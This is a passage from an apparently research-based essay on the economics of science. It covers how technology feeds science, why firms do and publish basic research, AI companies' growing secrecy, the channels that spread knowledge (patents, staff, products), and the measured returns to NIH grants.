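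The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought this left out technology's influence on science. In "How Exogenous Is Science?" (1982) he objected to economists treating science as something that reaches the economy from outside. Practical people often get something to work before anyone can explain it, which gives scientists something to study. Industries also run into problems that only research can solve, as Bigo did with his vats. James Joule, whose family owned a brewery, wanted to know whether electric motors could replace steam engines, and his measurements helped establish the conservation of energy. Technology also provides the instruments that scientists use.

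Rosenberg points out that few physicists worked on solids before the transistor, and a great many did afterwards, because results in the field had suddenly become valuable. Companies and governments paid for much of that research on purpose. Technology therefore increased *D* as well as supplying *yT*, so counting only accidental byproducts would underestimate its influence. This makes technology look less like a substitute for a science budget, since in this case it created a reason to have a larger one.

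Donald Stokes, a political scientist, disputed the idea that research must aim at either understanding or use. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) he classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he worked out the structure of the atom. Thomas Edison sought only use, and discouraged his staff from pursuing the science behind their inventions. Pasteur sought both. The *Frascati* definitions have no category for this combination, because basic research is defined as work with no particular application in view. A statistician following them would probably have classified Pasteur's Lille experiments as applied research, so official figures may understate how much fundamental science is paid for by budgets for practical work.

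Mills (2021), in *The Case Against 'STEM'*, defends the distinction between science and technology, which some people have concluded is obsolete. He accepts that the two now depend on each other, but thinks this has made their differences harder to see. He argues that the more useful science becomes, the more technology overshadows it, until people neglect knowledge that nobody had a purpose in mind for, including some that would have turned out to be useful.

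Matt Ridley went much further than Rosenberg. In the Wall Street Journal in 2015, he called deep scientific insights "the fruits that fall from the tree of technological change" and concluded that basic research doesn't need government money. Backreaction's *What is basic science and what is it good for?* (2015) reports his two main reasons. The first is that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that it would have arrived whoever was paying. The second is that it is hard to find a correlation between a country's public spending on science and its economic growth.

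The view that science is a byproduct of technology has more merit than its critics usually allow. Britain industrialised with very little state support for research, and the steam engine came long before thermodynamics. If *y* is high, a country that cuts its science budget loses less than scientists predict.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who writes the blog Backreaction, replied that we should expect the correlation to be missing. Scientists publish across borders, so a country can let others pay for a discovery and then put its own people to work on it. If every country did so, the discoveries would stop. She thinks simultaneous discoverers were mostly building on the same published knowledge, which someone had to produce. She also doubts that tinkering can still find new laws of nature, because a modern experimenter has to know what to build before building it. Semiconductors and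 lasers came from theories that were decades old.

Ridley's evidence fits the steam engine well but DNA poorly. It shows that *y* was well above zero in fields with a busy industry, but it is weak evidence about fields that had none. Famous cases can't establish the average *y*, because historians remember the workshop problems that led to great science and forget the thousands that led only to small improvements, such as a slightly better valve.

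People have also used the idea that technology drives science to support opposing political positions. Ridley used it to argue for markets. Deichmann, following the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, writes that the official Soviet theory after 1930 was that every step in science had answered a practical need. Soviet officials concluded that pure science deserved no independence, and under Trofim Lysenko they suppressed genetics for decades.

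### Why firms pay for basic research

Some firms do basic research even though knowledge leaks and the value of a discovery is hard to capture. Rosenberg examined why in "Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?" (1990). Some firms begin it by accident while solving a practical problem. Others hope to be first to market and profit from the lead, even if rivals eventually learn the science. He also argued that a firm needs its own researchers to understand research done elsewhere, and compared doing basic research to buying "a ticket of admission to an information network".

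Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had developed a similar idea in 1989, which they called *absorptive capacity*. In their model, the knowledge that a firm can use is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *U*),

where *M* is the firm's own research, *R* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of that research that leaks out, and *U* is knowledge from universities and other outsiders. The firm can absorb only a share *γ* of what is available, and *γ* rises as the firm does more research of its own.

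Suppose 80 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm that does 10 units of research and can absorb a tenth of that knowledge has 18 units it can use. If it raises its own research to 14 units and can then absorb a fifth, it has 30. The four extra units of research have added twelve units of usable knowledge, eight of which other people paid for.

Leaks therefore discourage research by helping a firm's rivals, but they also encourage it by giving the firm more to absorb. Nelson and Arrow had considered mainly the first effect. Cohen and Levinthal showed that a firm has to spend money to understand even freely available knowledge, and that this spending produces more knowledge.

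Firms also have other reasons to publish research. Scientists like to publish, and many will accept a job more readily if the employer lets them. Published trials persuade doctors to prescribe a drug, and published research can reassure investors that a young company knows what it is doing.

Absorptive capacity explains American history less well. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues point out that American companies took up research when the country's universities still lagged behind the world's best, and argue that firms in the 1920s were compensating for that weakness. Absorbing outside science therefore can't be the main reason firms built their laboratories, though it may explain why they kept them later.

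### Large firms kept patenting and published less

Corporate laboratories brought their owners mixed financial returns. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made far more money from it than Xerox did. Xerox still earned enough from the laser printer to cover its investment in the centre. From the 1980s, many firms closed their laboratories, shrank them or shifted them to shorter-term research.

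Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) measured this retreat in *Killing the Golden Goose?*. They matched scientific papers and patents to listed American companies, and based most of their estimates on 1,014 firms that had at least one patent. Among firms that did research and development, the share that published a scientific paper in a given year fell from 30% in 1980 to about 10% in 2007. Over the same period, the share that obtained patents rose from 20% to nearly 30%.

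A change in the kinds of company listed on the stock market could produce that pattern, so they also followed individual firms over time. Publications per dollar of accumulated research spending, weighted by citations, fell by an amount equal to 66% of the sample average. Patents per dollar also fell, which weakens the contrast between the two. The difference is clearer in how investors valued them. In 1980, a firm with 10% more publications than a similar firm was worth about 0.7% more, but by 2007 it was worth only 0.2% more. For patents, the figure rose from 0.7% to 1.8%.

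Firms might have been doing as much science as ever but hiding it, in which case *s* fell and *m* did not. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a secretive firm should stop publishing in applied journals first, because those papers are closest to products, but the fall came mainly in journals of basic research. Second, if scientists were still doing the research but not publishing it, companies that bought their firms should still have paid for them. Arora and colleagues examined the prices in 29,752 acquisitions. In the earlier half of the period, a firm with 10% more publications sold for about 1.7% more, but in the later half publications added nothing to the price. Scientists whose firms were acquired after 1996 also published less afterward, unlike those in earlier deals.

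Neither test is conclusive. The journal classification covered about 40% of the papers, and only 971 of the acquired firms had published anything. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018), the final version of the study, says that changes in publication practices are unlikely to be the main explanation, though secrecy may still play some part. American businesses also still pay for about a third of basic research.

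Science had not become less useful to inventors. Patents kept citing scientific papers at the same rate, and the papers they cited were no older than before. Firms that published also cited more recent science than firms that did not, as one would expect if doing research helps a company absorb science. The large firms still used science, but more of it came from universities and small companies.

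The study links the retreat to narrower firms and to competition from Chinese imports. Compared with the firms that narrowed their business least, those that narrowed it most cut their publications by an amount equal to 87% of the sample average. This fits Nelson's argument about firms with many product lines. Better university research may also have contributed. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that university inventions reduce firms' demand for their own research, while university-trained people help firms innovate.

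More patents do not necessarily mean more invention. The United States strengthened patent rights from the early 1980s, which gave firms a reason to patent inventions they would once have left unpatented. Fortune 500 companies' share of the R&D 100 awards, a prize for notable new technologies, fell from 41% in 1971 to 6% in 2006. Large firms may have been moving to smaller improvements as well as leaving the science to others.

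Large companies appear to have been producing less scientific knowledge along with their technology well before AI could invent anything. People still understood the science behind these companies' patents, but fewer of those people worked for the companies.

### What happens when rivals use the research

A firm that publishes its research may help a competitor. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tried to measure how much this discourages research. They collected about 800,000 papers by scientists at American companies between 1980 and 2015 and looked for patents that cited them. A citation suggests that the company holding the patent used the research, whether that company was the publishing firm or a competitor. The researchers gave competitors' citations more weight the more the two companies' products overlapped.

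The 2020 manuscript of the paper compares each of 3,807 firms with itself over time, controlling for its research spending and patents. It relates a firm's publications to citations from up to two years earlier. Each additional citation by a rival was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation by the firm's own patents with about 0.3 more. Firms in the sample that published averaged 19 papers a year, though the typical firm published only one.

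When a field booms, a firm and its rivals may both do more research, and the rivals may cite more papers, which could hide part of the effect. The paper therefore uses differences in state tax credits for research. A credit makes it cheaper for a rival to invent, and so leads to more citations, without making the first firm's science more promising. The figures of 0.2 and 0.3 come from this method, which roughly doubled the estimated effect of rivals. Even so, the paper does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

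Stock prices moved in the same direction. Research was worth more to a firm that used it in its own patents and less to one whose rivals used it. The size of this effect is much less certain, because the estimate became eleven times larger when the authors included the tax credits in their analysis, and its margin of error grew even more.

Firms can't easily avoid the problem by publishing only their useless results. The research most useful to a firm was also the most likely to help other companies. Papers that the firm's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

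The results give some support to Cohen and Levinthal too. Firms published more when others working on similar technology published more, perhaps because there was more to absorb, although a promising field would also attract all of them at once. Still, the balance has shifted against firms that publish. In 1990 patents cited research by the same company about as often as research by a rival, but by 2015 they cited rivals' research twice as often as their own company's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

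Spillovers to rivals complicate the joint-product argument. They benefit society because a second company can use what the first one learned, but they also give the first company a reason to learn less or publish less. Where competitors benefit most, a high knowledge yield can therefore lead companies to produce or share less knowledge.

### How much AI companies publish

For some years, AI was an exception to the corporate retreat from science. Large technology companies hired academics by promising that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. They had good reason to worry about rivals, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google's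 researchers published in 2017.

Counts of papers show that the companies' share has declined but not collapsed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The number of papers at these conferences grew tenfold over the decade, so companies could lose share while publishing more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar turning point in funding. Industry funded 0.6% of AI papers in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but its share declined after 2020. The study suggests that companies were moving from conferences to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing, which a count of conference papers would miss.

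The papers that do appear have become more open. The proportion of experimental papers that both shared their code and used public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues offer an explanation that makes this less encouraging: companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, written by people with academic habits.

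A small number of papers can have much of the influence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Five companies produced the equivalent of 1,527 papers and six American universities produced 3,578. The companies' papers averaged about 78 citations and the universities' about 22. OpenAI produced 64 papers and Anthropic 62, even counting research posts on their websites. If a company like that withholds a few important results, a count of papers will hardly show the loss.

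These counts end in March 2025 at the latest, and the later evidence is mostly about what companies disclose about their products. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Companies no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or number of parameters for several of the most resource-intensive models to build, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stanford University (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, well below the year before.

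Such disclosure is only a rough guide to scientific knowledge. The index also covers matters such as environmental impact, and a company could reveal every parameter of a model without anyone learning why it works. But outside researchers who don't know how a company trained a model can't easily find out which of its choices mattered, or repeat the work to check. In June 2026 The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, was urging AI researchers to publish openly rather than join the big technology companies, because the leading AI companies were publishing less of their research.

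## How knowledge passes from inventors to other people

A company's knowledge can still spread after it stops publishing. The company may still describe its inventions in patents, its engineers may take jobs elsewhere, and its customers can take the product apart. The second half of the third premise, that understanding spreads, depends on all of these channels. In the joint-product model, they determine *s*, the share of new knowledge that becomes public.

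In 1994 Wesley Cohen and colleagues asked managers of American corporate laboratories what had helped a recent project. About 62% rated publications moderately or very important, compared with 51% for informal exchange and 49% for patents. Conferences, rivals' products and newly hired staff ranked lower. In Japan, patents ranked first, at 85%. The question covered only one project, so it would have missed most of what the staff had learned as students.

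### The reward for being first

A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists do this eagerly because the only property they can have in a discovery is recognition for making it first. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought bitterly over who had invented calculus because recognition was the only way either could own it.

People can claim to have discovered something first without revealing what they found. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which let him claim the discovery while keeping the law secret. He published the solution two years later. Journals made this tactic less useful by giving credit for results that readers could examine.

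The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in "Toward a New Economics of Science" (1994), asked what purpose is served by rewarding the first scientist to report a result. Nobody can easily tell whether a scientist who found nothing was lazy or unlucky, so it is hard to pay scientists for effort. Other scientists can reward results instead, and they gain little by rewarding the second person to report the same one. Rewarding only the first also makes scientists disclose quickly, because a rival may publish tomorrow. But scientists who weren't first would earn nothing, and few people would choose such a career. Universities reduce this risk by paying a salary for teaching, so the pairing of teaching and research, which Arrow called a lucky accident, works as a kind of insurance.

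On this account, science differs from commercial research more in its rules about disclosure than in its subject. A chemist who would gain by publishing a new compound at a university might gain by keeping it secret at a company. Even at a university, a scientist competing with a rival has reason to publish a result but withhold the data or technique that would help the rival reach the next one.

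Companies can offer money in place of recognition. If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay from an employer that allows it, but comparing salaries across scientists can hide this because some are more able than others. Suppose a very able biologist can earn $110,000 in a job that allows publishing and $120,000 in one that doesn't, while a less able biologist can earn $80,000 and $90,000 in the same two kinds of job. If only the more able biologist chooses to publish, that biologist earns $20,000 more than the other, even though publishing would cost either of them $10,000. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing several job offers to the same biologist. The offers with more scientific freedom paid less, including among jobs outside universities, but this result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

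*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing for nothing, while others wanted compensation. Those who published mainly to get better jobs wanted less than those who published to advance knowledge. More able and better trained scientists wanted more. A company with enough money can therefore keep its scientists from publishing, though it will have to pay the most to those whose work others would most like to read.

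### Scientists cut off from foreign journals

The First World War interrupted the flow of published research between scientists who had relied on it. Scientists in the Allied countries lost most of their contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners in 1914, then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the delays using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918.

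The share of citations going to the enemy's recent work fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Scientists had probably not seen these papers. If they had been withholding citations out of spite, citations to the enemy's prewar papers would have fallen in the same way, and they did not.

American biochemists had depended on leading research from abroad, and after 1914 their output of papers fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had depended on research from home. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research from the other side in the war lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

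The isolated scientists also contributed less to later technology. Iaria and colleagues collected words that first appeared in the titles of papers between 1905 and 1930, then searched for them in more than 2.5 million American patents. "Magnetron", the name of a device that later generated microwaves for radar, appeared 9,638 times. Scientists who had relied on research from the other side introduced fewer words that appeared in patents.

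Other wartime disruptions, besides the interrupted mail, could also explain the results. But the isolated scientists did not die in unusual numbers, and the results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who were the most involved in weapons work, and when they made comparisons within the same field and the same alliance. Visits and congresses stopped at the same time as the journals, so their effects can't be separated in this study.

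### The patent bargain

A government gives inventors the right to exclude others from using their inventions for a limited time, and in return they must publicly describe how the inventions work. American law requires a description in "full, clear, concise and exact terms" that would let someone skilled in the field make and use the invention. In 1974 the US Supreme Court called 17 years of exclusive use a "high price", which the government accepts on the assumption that disclosure will lead to further advances.

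Patent law requires inventors to explain how to make an invention, but not why it works. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a rubber tyre and wrote that an inventor may be "baldly empirical", seeing nothing beyond his experiments and their result. A patent can therefore describe how to make something even if nobody understands why it works.

Inventors can keep even the recipe for an invention secret by not applying for a patent. Secrecy makes most sense for a factory process, which rivals can't see and the inventor could hardly tell if they copied. If rivals could work out the invention from the product anyway, the inventor gives up little by describing it in a patent.

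Critics of the patent bargain say that applicants seek broad protection while revealing as little as possible. They add that American engineers have a reason not to read patents, because a court can triple the damages for deliberate infringement. The legal scholar Lisa Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers about whether they read patents, and summarised the results in IPWatchdog (2013). 64% had read a patent, and 60% of those who looked in patents for scientific information found something useful, which is roughly 27% of all respondents. Most of those who had never read a patent assumed they would find nothing useful, and some complained of vague language and legal jargon. Even researchers in industry did not avoid patents for fear of a lawsuit. Only a fifth of the people she contacted replied, and three quarters of those worked at universities, so the survey is weaker evidence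 about corporate engineers.

A stronger test is whether people invent more when patents become easier to read. Before the internet, American inventors had to visit the Patent Office near Washington or one of its designated libraries to search the full patent collection. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and by 1997 every state had at least one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around new patent libraries with those around similar libraries that held other government documents. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8% to 20%, and the paper's preferred estimate is 18%. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, which is about as far as people would commute.

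Libraries applied to join the programme, so they may have joined where invention was about to grow anyway, though patenting had not been rising faster in those places beforehand. The new patents also used words that were new to the area but already appeared in patents elsewhere, as one would expect if inventors were learning from the documents. Furman and colleagues found the largest effect in chemistry, where a patent can specify a molecule exactly. The effect was weaker in other fields, which gives the critics some support.

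The timing of publication also affects how soon other people can learn from a patent application. Until 2000 the Patent Office disclosed an application only when it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law required publication 18 months after filing, although applicants who didn't want foreign patents could opt out. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed early publication because they thought it would hurt small inventors.

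Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, matched 316,563 American patent applications with European applications for the same inventions. Europe already published applications at 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the American ones. After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more over ten years, and the early citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner. Very similar patents also overlapped less, which suggests that fewer firms were duplicating each other's work. Firms whose patent publication the law brought forward by about 16 extra months raised their research spending by about 4%, contrary to what the laureates had feared. The paper's final version estimates that the law sped up disclosure by about 1.5 years, down from two in the earlier version.

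The European documents were already public, so the study probably understates what inventors would lose if nobody published. But patent examiners add many citations, so some of the increase may reflect what examiners found rather than what inventors learned. Citations and patent counts also don't measure understanding, since a chemist can adapt a rival's recipe without knowing why it works.

Early publication can help the inventor as well. Hegde and Luo found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018) that early publication brought biomedical licensing deals forward by about 10 months. A buyer can read a published application before bargaining, which eases Arrow's paradox.

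### Inventions the government kept secret

Governments sometimes close several channels at once. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, including inventions in radar and synthetic materials. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office cancelled nearly all the orders in November 1945, so the secrecy could have lasted anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when the inventor applied.

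Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to test whether secret patents were more likely to be cited later if their secrecy had been short, comparing them with other patents from the same year and technical field. He found no difference across all the patents. Among inventors outside the wartime research agency, however, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The agency's contractors could get permission to share their inventions with trusted suppliers, which may explain why long secrecy did not visibly reduce citations to their patents. An effect that appears in only part of the sample is weaker evidence, but Gross found a similar pattern in how often later patents used new words from the titles of secret ones.

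The gap came mainly from patents that other people filed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Inventors had missed a round of improvements to the secret work, but they had not permanently forgotten it.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found a larger effect in peacetime. They identified 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that the government had temporarily kept secret. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, they studied the older patents that the secret ones had built on. While the secrecy lasted, these older patents led to 40% fewer new inventions than similar patents whose successors were public, and the loss continued after the secrecy ended. The larger figure is unsurprising because they compared secrecy with openness, whereas Gross compared long secrecy with short.

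Inventors under these orders also could not give talks, publish papers or show the invention to customers. The 40% therefore measures what people lose when an inventor shares nothing, and the missing patent document accounts for only part of that loss. The estimate also relies on comparing similar patents because the orders were not assigned at random, and inventions with military uses may differ from the rest in ways the matching missed.

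### What documents leave out

Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for instance, can't explain how they keep their balance. This kind of know-how is called *tacit knowledge*. It is hard to write down, and people pass it on by working together.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but nobody he met had built a working laser from publications alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. For example, certain wires had to be very short, but a circuit diagram does not show wire length. An author can unintentionally leave out such a detail because nobody has yet noticed that it matters.

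AT&T taught its transistor licensees in person rather than relying on documents. In April 1952, engineers from about 40 companies, each of which had paid $25,000 towards future royalties, spent nine days at lectures and factory visits. AT&T stood to earn more if its licensees could make transistors, and it was also fighting an antitrust suit.

American chemical firms struggled to make German dyes. After the First World War, the US government licensed German patents to them without the owners' consent, but the resulting rise in American patenting, which Iaria and colleagues mention, came in the 1930s. In the meantime, Du Pont recruited German dye chemists, who could supply knowledge that the patents left out.

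### Collaborators and students

If scientists learn from their most eminent collaborators, they should do worse after losing one. But scientists choose their collaborators, and may gradually stop working with one who is ageing. To avoid this problem, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 pairs of these scientists and their collaborators, and compared the collaborators with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors were still alive. After an eminent scientist died, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

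The collaborators seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. They did worse if they worked on topics close to the star's, but no worse if the star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Close and recent collaborators suffered only slightly more than others, and the difference could have been due to chance. This fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of hands-on skill, so the study is better evidence that knowledge passes between people than that the knowledge is tacit.

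A star scientist can also hold back work by outsiders. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star's death, scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more in the field. Their papers drew on different earlier research and often received many citations. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a living leader, so the field as a whole may not suffer from a death that sets back the star's collaborators.

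The study of sudden deaths followed established faculty rather than students, who may depend more on their teachers. Fabian Waldinger examined students in German mathematics departments after the Nazi government dismissed many of the professors. Doctoral students whose departments lost leading mathematicians were less likely to publish their dissertations in top journals or become professors. He found no comparable loss among the colleagues who remained, perhaps because beginners often can't learn from papers the way established mathematicians can.

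Professors pass on what they know because universities pay them to, and because students do much of the work in a laboratory. Companies likewise train new engineers because they need their work. AI may remove the need for junior employees' work, in which case less knowledge would be passed on this way.

### Employees who leave

When engineers leave a company, they take what they know with them, even if the company owns the patents. Samuel Slater trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to America in 1789 despite a British law forbidding skilled textile workers to leave, and rebuilt the machinery there largely from memory. William Shockley took his knowledge of transistors from Bell Labs to his own company in California. Eight of his staff left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel.

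Employers tolerate some loss of staff and their knowledge to rivals because they also hire from those rivals. They can try to prevent it with contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor, or with shares that staff forfeit if they leave early. California's courts generally refuse to enforce bans on joining competitors. Michigan's courts also refused until 1985, when the state repealed its law against such bans, apparently by accident. Matt Marx and colleagues found that Michigan's inventors then changed jobs less often, especially those with narrow specialities.

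### Taking the product apart

Buyers can study a product to learn how it works, and in 1974 the US Supreme Court accepted this as a fair way to discover a trade secret. To build a computer compatible with IBM's in the early 1980s, Compaq had some of its engineers work out what a key IBM program did. Other engineers, who had never seen the program, then wrote one that did the same things.

It is easier to learn from a product what its maker built than what its maker discovered along the way. A chemist can work out the structure of a drug from a pill, but not which other compounds failed. Yet buyers sometimes learn more than the maker knew. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 without knowing how it relieved pain. In 1971 John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, used aspirin to show that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

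Sellers can prevent buyers from studying a product by keeping it and selling only its results, as companies do when they run software on their own computers. Buyers may also learn little about a manufacturing process from examining the goods it produces.

### Which channels need an inventor who understands

Suppose a company's machine designs an alloy that resists cracking, and neither the machine nor anyone at the company can explain why. The company could still publish the composition and sell the metal. It could probably also patent the alloy if a person had contributed enough to the design, because American courts require a human inventor but don't require the inventor to know why the invention works. A metallurgist elsewhere could buy a sample and look for the reason. But the people who made the alloy could not take an explanation to another firm or teach it to students. The table applies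 the same assumption to each channel.

| Channel | Does it need a human inventor who understands the invention? | What can still reach other people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a result | No | A formula, design or proof that others can use |
| Publishing an explanation | Someone must understand, but it need not be the inventor | Nothing until someone works out the explanation |
| Patents | No | Instructions for making and using the invention |
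| Training | Yes, to teach why the invention works | Skill in making it or in running the machine that designed it |
| People changing jobs | Yes, to carry the explanation to a new employer | Practical skill and knowledge of what the company has tried |
| Study of the product | No | Its structure and behaviour, from which others may work out an explanation |

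## What public research yields to firms and other researchers

Knowledge that spreads benefits people only if they use it. Economists have measured the benefits mainly for government-funded research, because governments keep public records of their grants. The best studies find that this research leads companies to invent more and spend more on their own research. The reasons are less clear, and one of these studies casts doubt on how much published papers contribute.

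### Why cause is hard to establish

Funders put money where they expect progress, so a field may get more grants and more patents for the same reason. The leukaemia drug Gleevec, for example, blocks a faulty signal inside cancer cells, and its success gave both governments and drug companies a reason to study such signals. Suppose a field receives an extra $10 million in grants and then produces eight more patents than a similar field that received nothing. If companies would have produced six of the eight anyway, the grants led to only two, and comparing the two fields overstates the grants' effect fourfold.

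Public money can also pay for work that a company would otherwise have done itself, which economists call *crowding out*. The company's patents may then cite government-funded papers even though the funding led to no additional inventions.

The benefits also take a long time to appear. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) tracks 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2005. Within ten years, only about 20% of the grants from the early 1980s had led to research that a patent cited. The benefits may also appear in another field. If the National Cancer Institute pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, the results may help researchers who study how tissue regrows, and counting only cancer drugs would leave out that benefit.

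Economists usually trace the influence of research through the papers that patents cite. This method misses influence that passes through a scientist who trained on a grant and then joined a company, or through a conversation at a conference. It also misses a paper that influenced a second paper, if the patent cites only the second. Applicants cite some papers only to satisfy patent law, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper.

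A study of a whole country's productivity would capture the benefits of public research wherever they arose. But Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that data for the United States cover only one country over about 70 years. Studies of firms or fields have far more observations, though they miss benefits that fall outside the firms or fields they follow.

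### Patents that build on health research

Universities and hospitals must tell the US government when a federal grant leads to one of their own patents. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) used these reports to examine 365,380 NIH grants, nearly all of those from 1980 to 2007. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4% of the grants, while private companies' patents cited papers from 31%. Politicians who judge research by how many patents universities obtain therefore miss most of its links to industry.

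Links to approved drugs were much rarer. About 5% of grants led to a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug, and fewer than 1% were directly acknowledged in such a patent.

Basic research did about as well as applied research by this measure. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants that concerned a disease and 30% of those that did not. Grants for research on patients and grants for other research had almost identical rates, and work on simple organisms such as bacteria was nearly as likely to lead to a patent as work on more complex ones. These results count against both the belief that basic research is of no use to industry and Vannevar Bush's view that it is what drives technology. But the comparison probably understates the value of basic research, because its results serve mainly as inputs to other research, as Arrow stressed, and Li and colleagues counted only papers that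 patents cited directly.

A citation also can't show whether the company would have made its invention without the grant. To find out, Azoulay and colleagues used the way the NIH chooses what to fund. Expert committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications, and the NIH ranks each application against others that the same committee scored. Each NIH institute, which is responsible for an area such as cancer, then combines the committees' rankings into one list and funds applications from the top until it runs out of money.

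An application just above the cut-off is probably no better than one just below it, so some fields get extra money by luck. Suppose that cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five applications close to the cancer institute's cut-off, and that each application asks for $2 million. On average, a field in this position would win half its applications and receive $5 million. If cell signalling wins two grants and tumour physiology wins three, luck has given cell signalling $1 million less than the average and tumour physiology $1 million more. The actual study used the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and adjusted for the committees' scores. Lucky fields did not receive unusual amounts the year before or the year after, as one would expect if the extra money was a matter of luck.

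An extra $10 million in NIH grants led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure includes patents on similar research even if they cited no NIH-funded paper, so the increase is evidence that the grants did more than replace private research.

Many of the extra patents concerned other diseases. $10 million led to 1.4 more patents in the grant's intended disease area and 2.2 more in others. These are separate estimates, and they add up to more than 2.7 because the categories overlap. A company that paid for research on one disease would have found it hard to profit from much of what the research led to, as Nelson predicted.

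The estimate of 2.7 has a margin of error running from about zero to 5.3, and it changed as the researchers revised the paper. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of an early draft, gave 3.1, while the abstract of Azoulay and colleagues' working paper gives 2.3. A simpler method that did not rely on luck gave 3.6. That result is more statistically certain, but it is more likely to be skewed by the tendency of money to go to promising research. The method based on luck also can't show how a larger budget might draw more scientists into a field, because they had already written their applications when the lucky money arrived.

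### What $10 million in grants is worth

Azoulay and colleagues converted their estimates into dollars in two ways. One uses the amount that an additional patent adds to a drug or biotechnology company's stock market value. The other combines sales of new drugs with the finding that $10 million in grants led to 0.054 more patents on approved drugs. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

| Step | Using share prices | Using drug sales |
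|---|---|---|
| Extra patents per $10 million | 2.7 of any kind | 0.054 on approved drugs |
| Extra drugs, at eight patents per drug | – | 0.00675 |
| Value of each | $11.2 million per patent | $3.47 billion per drug |
| Value per $10 million of grants | $30.2 million | $23.4 million |

Based on the drug-sales figures, the government must spend about $1.5 billion on grants for each additional drug, which brings in $3.47 billion in sales over its lifetime. Each dollar of grants therefore leads to about $2.34 of sales.

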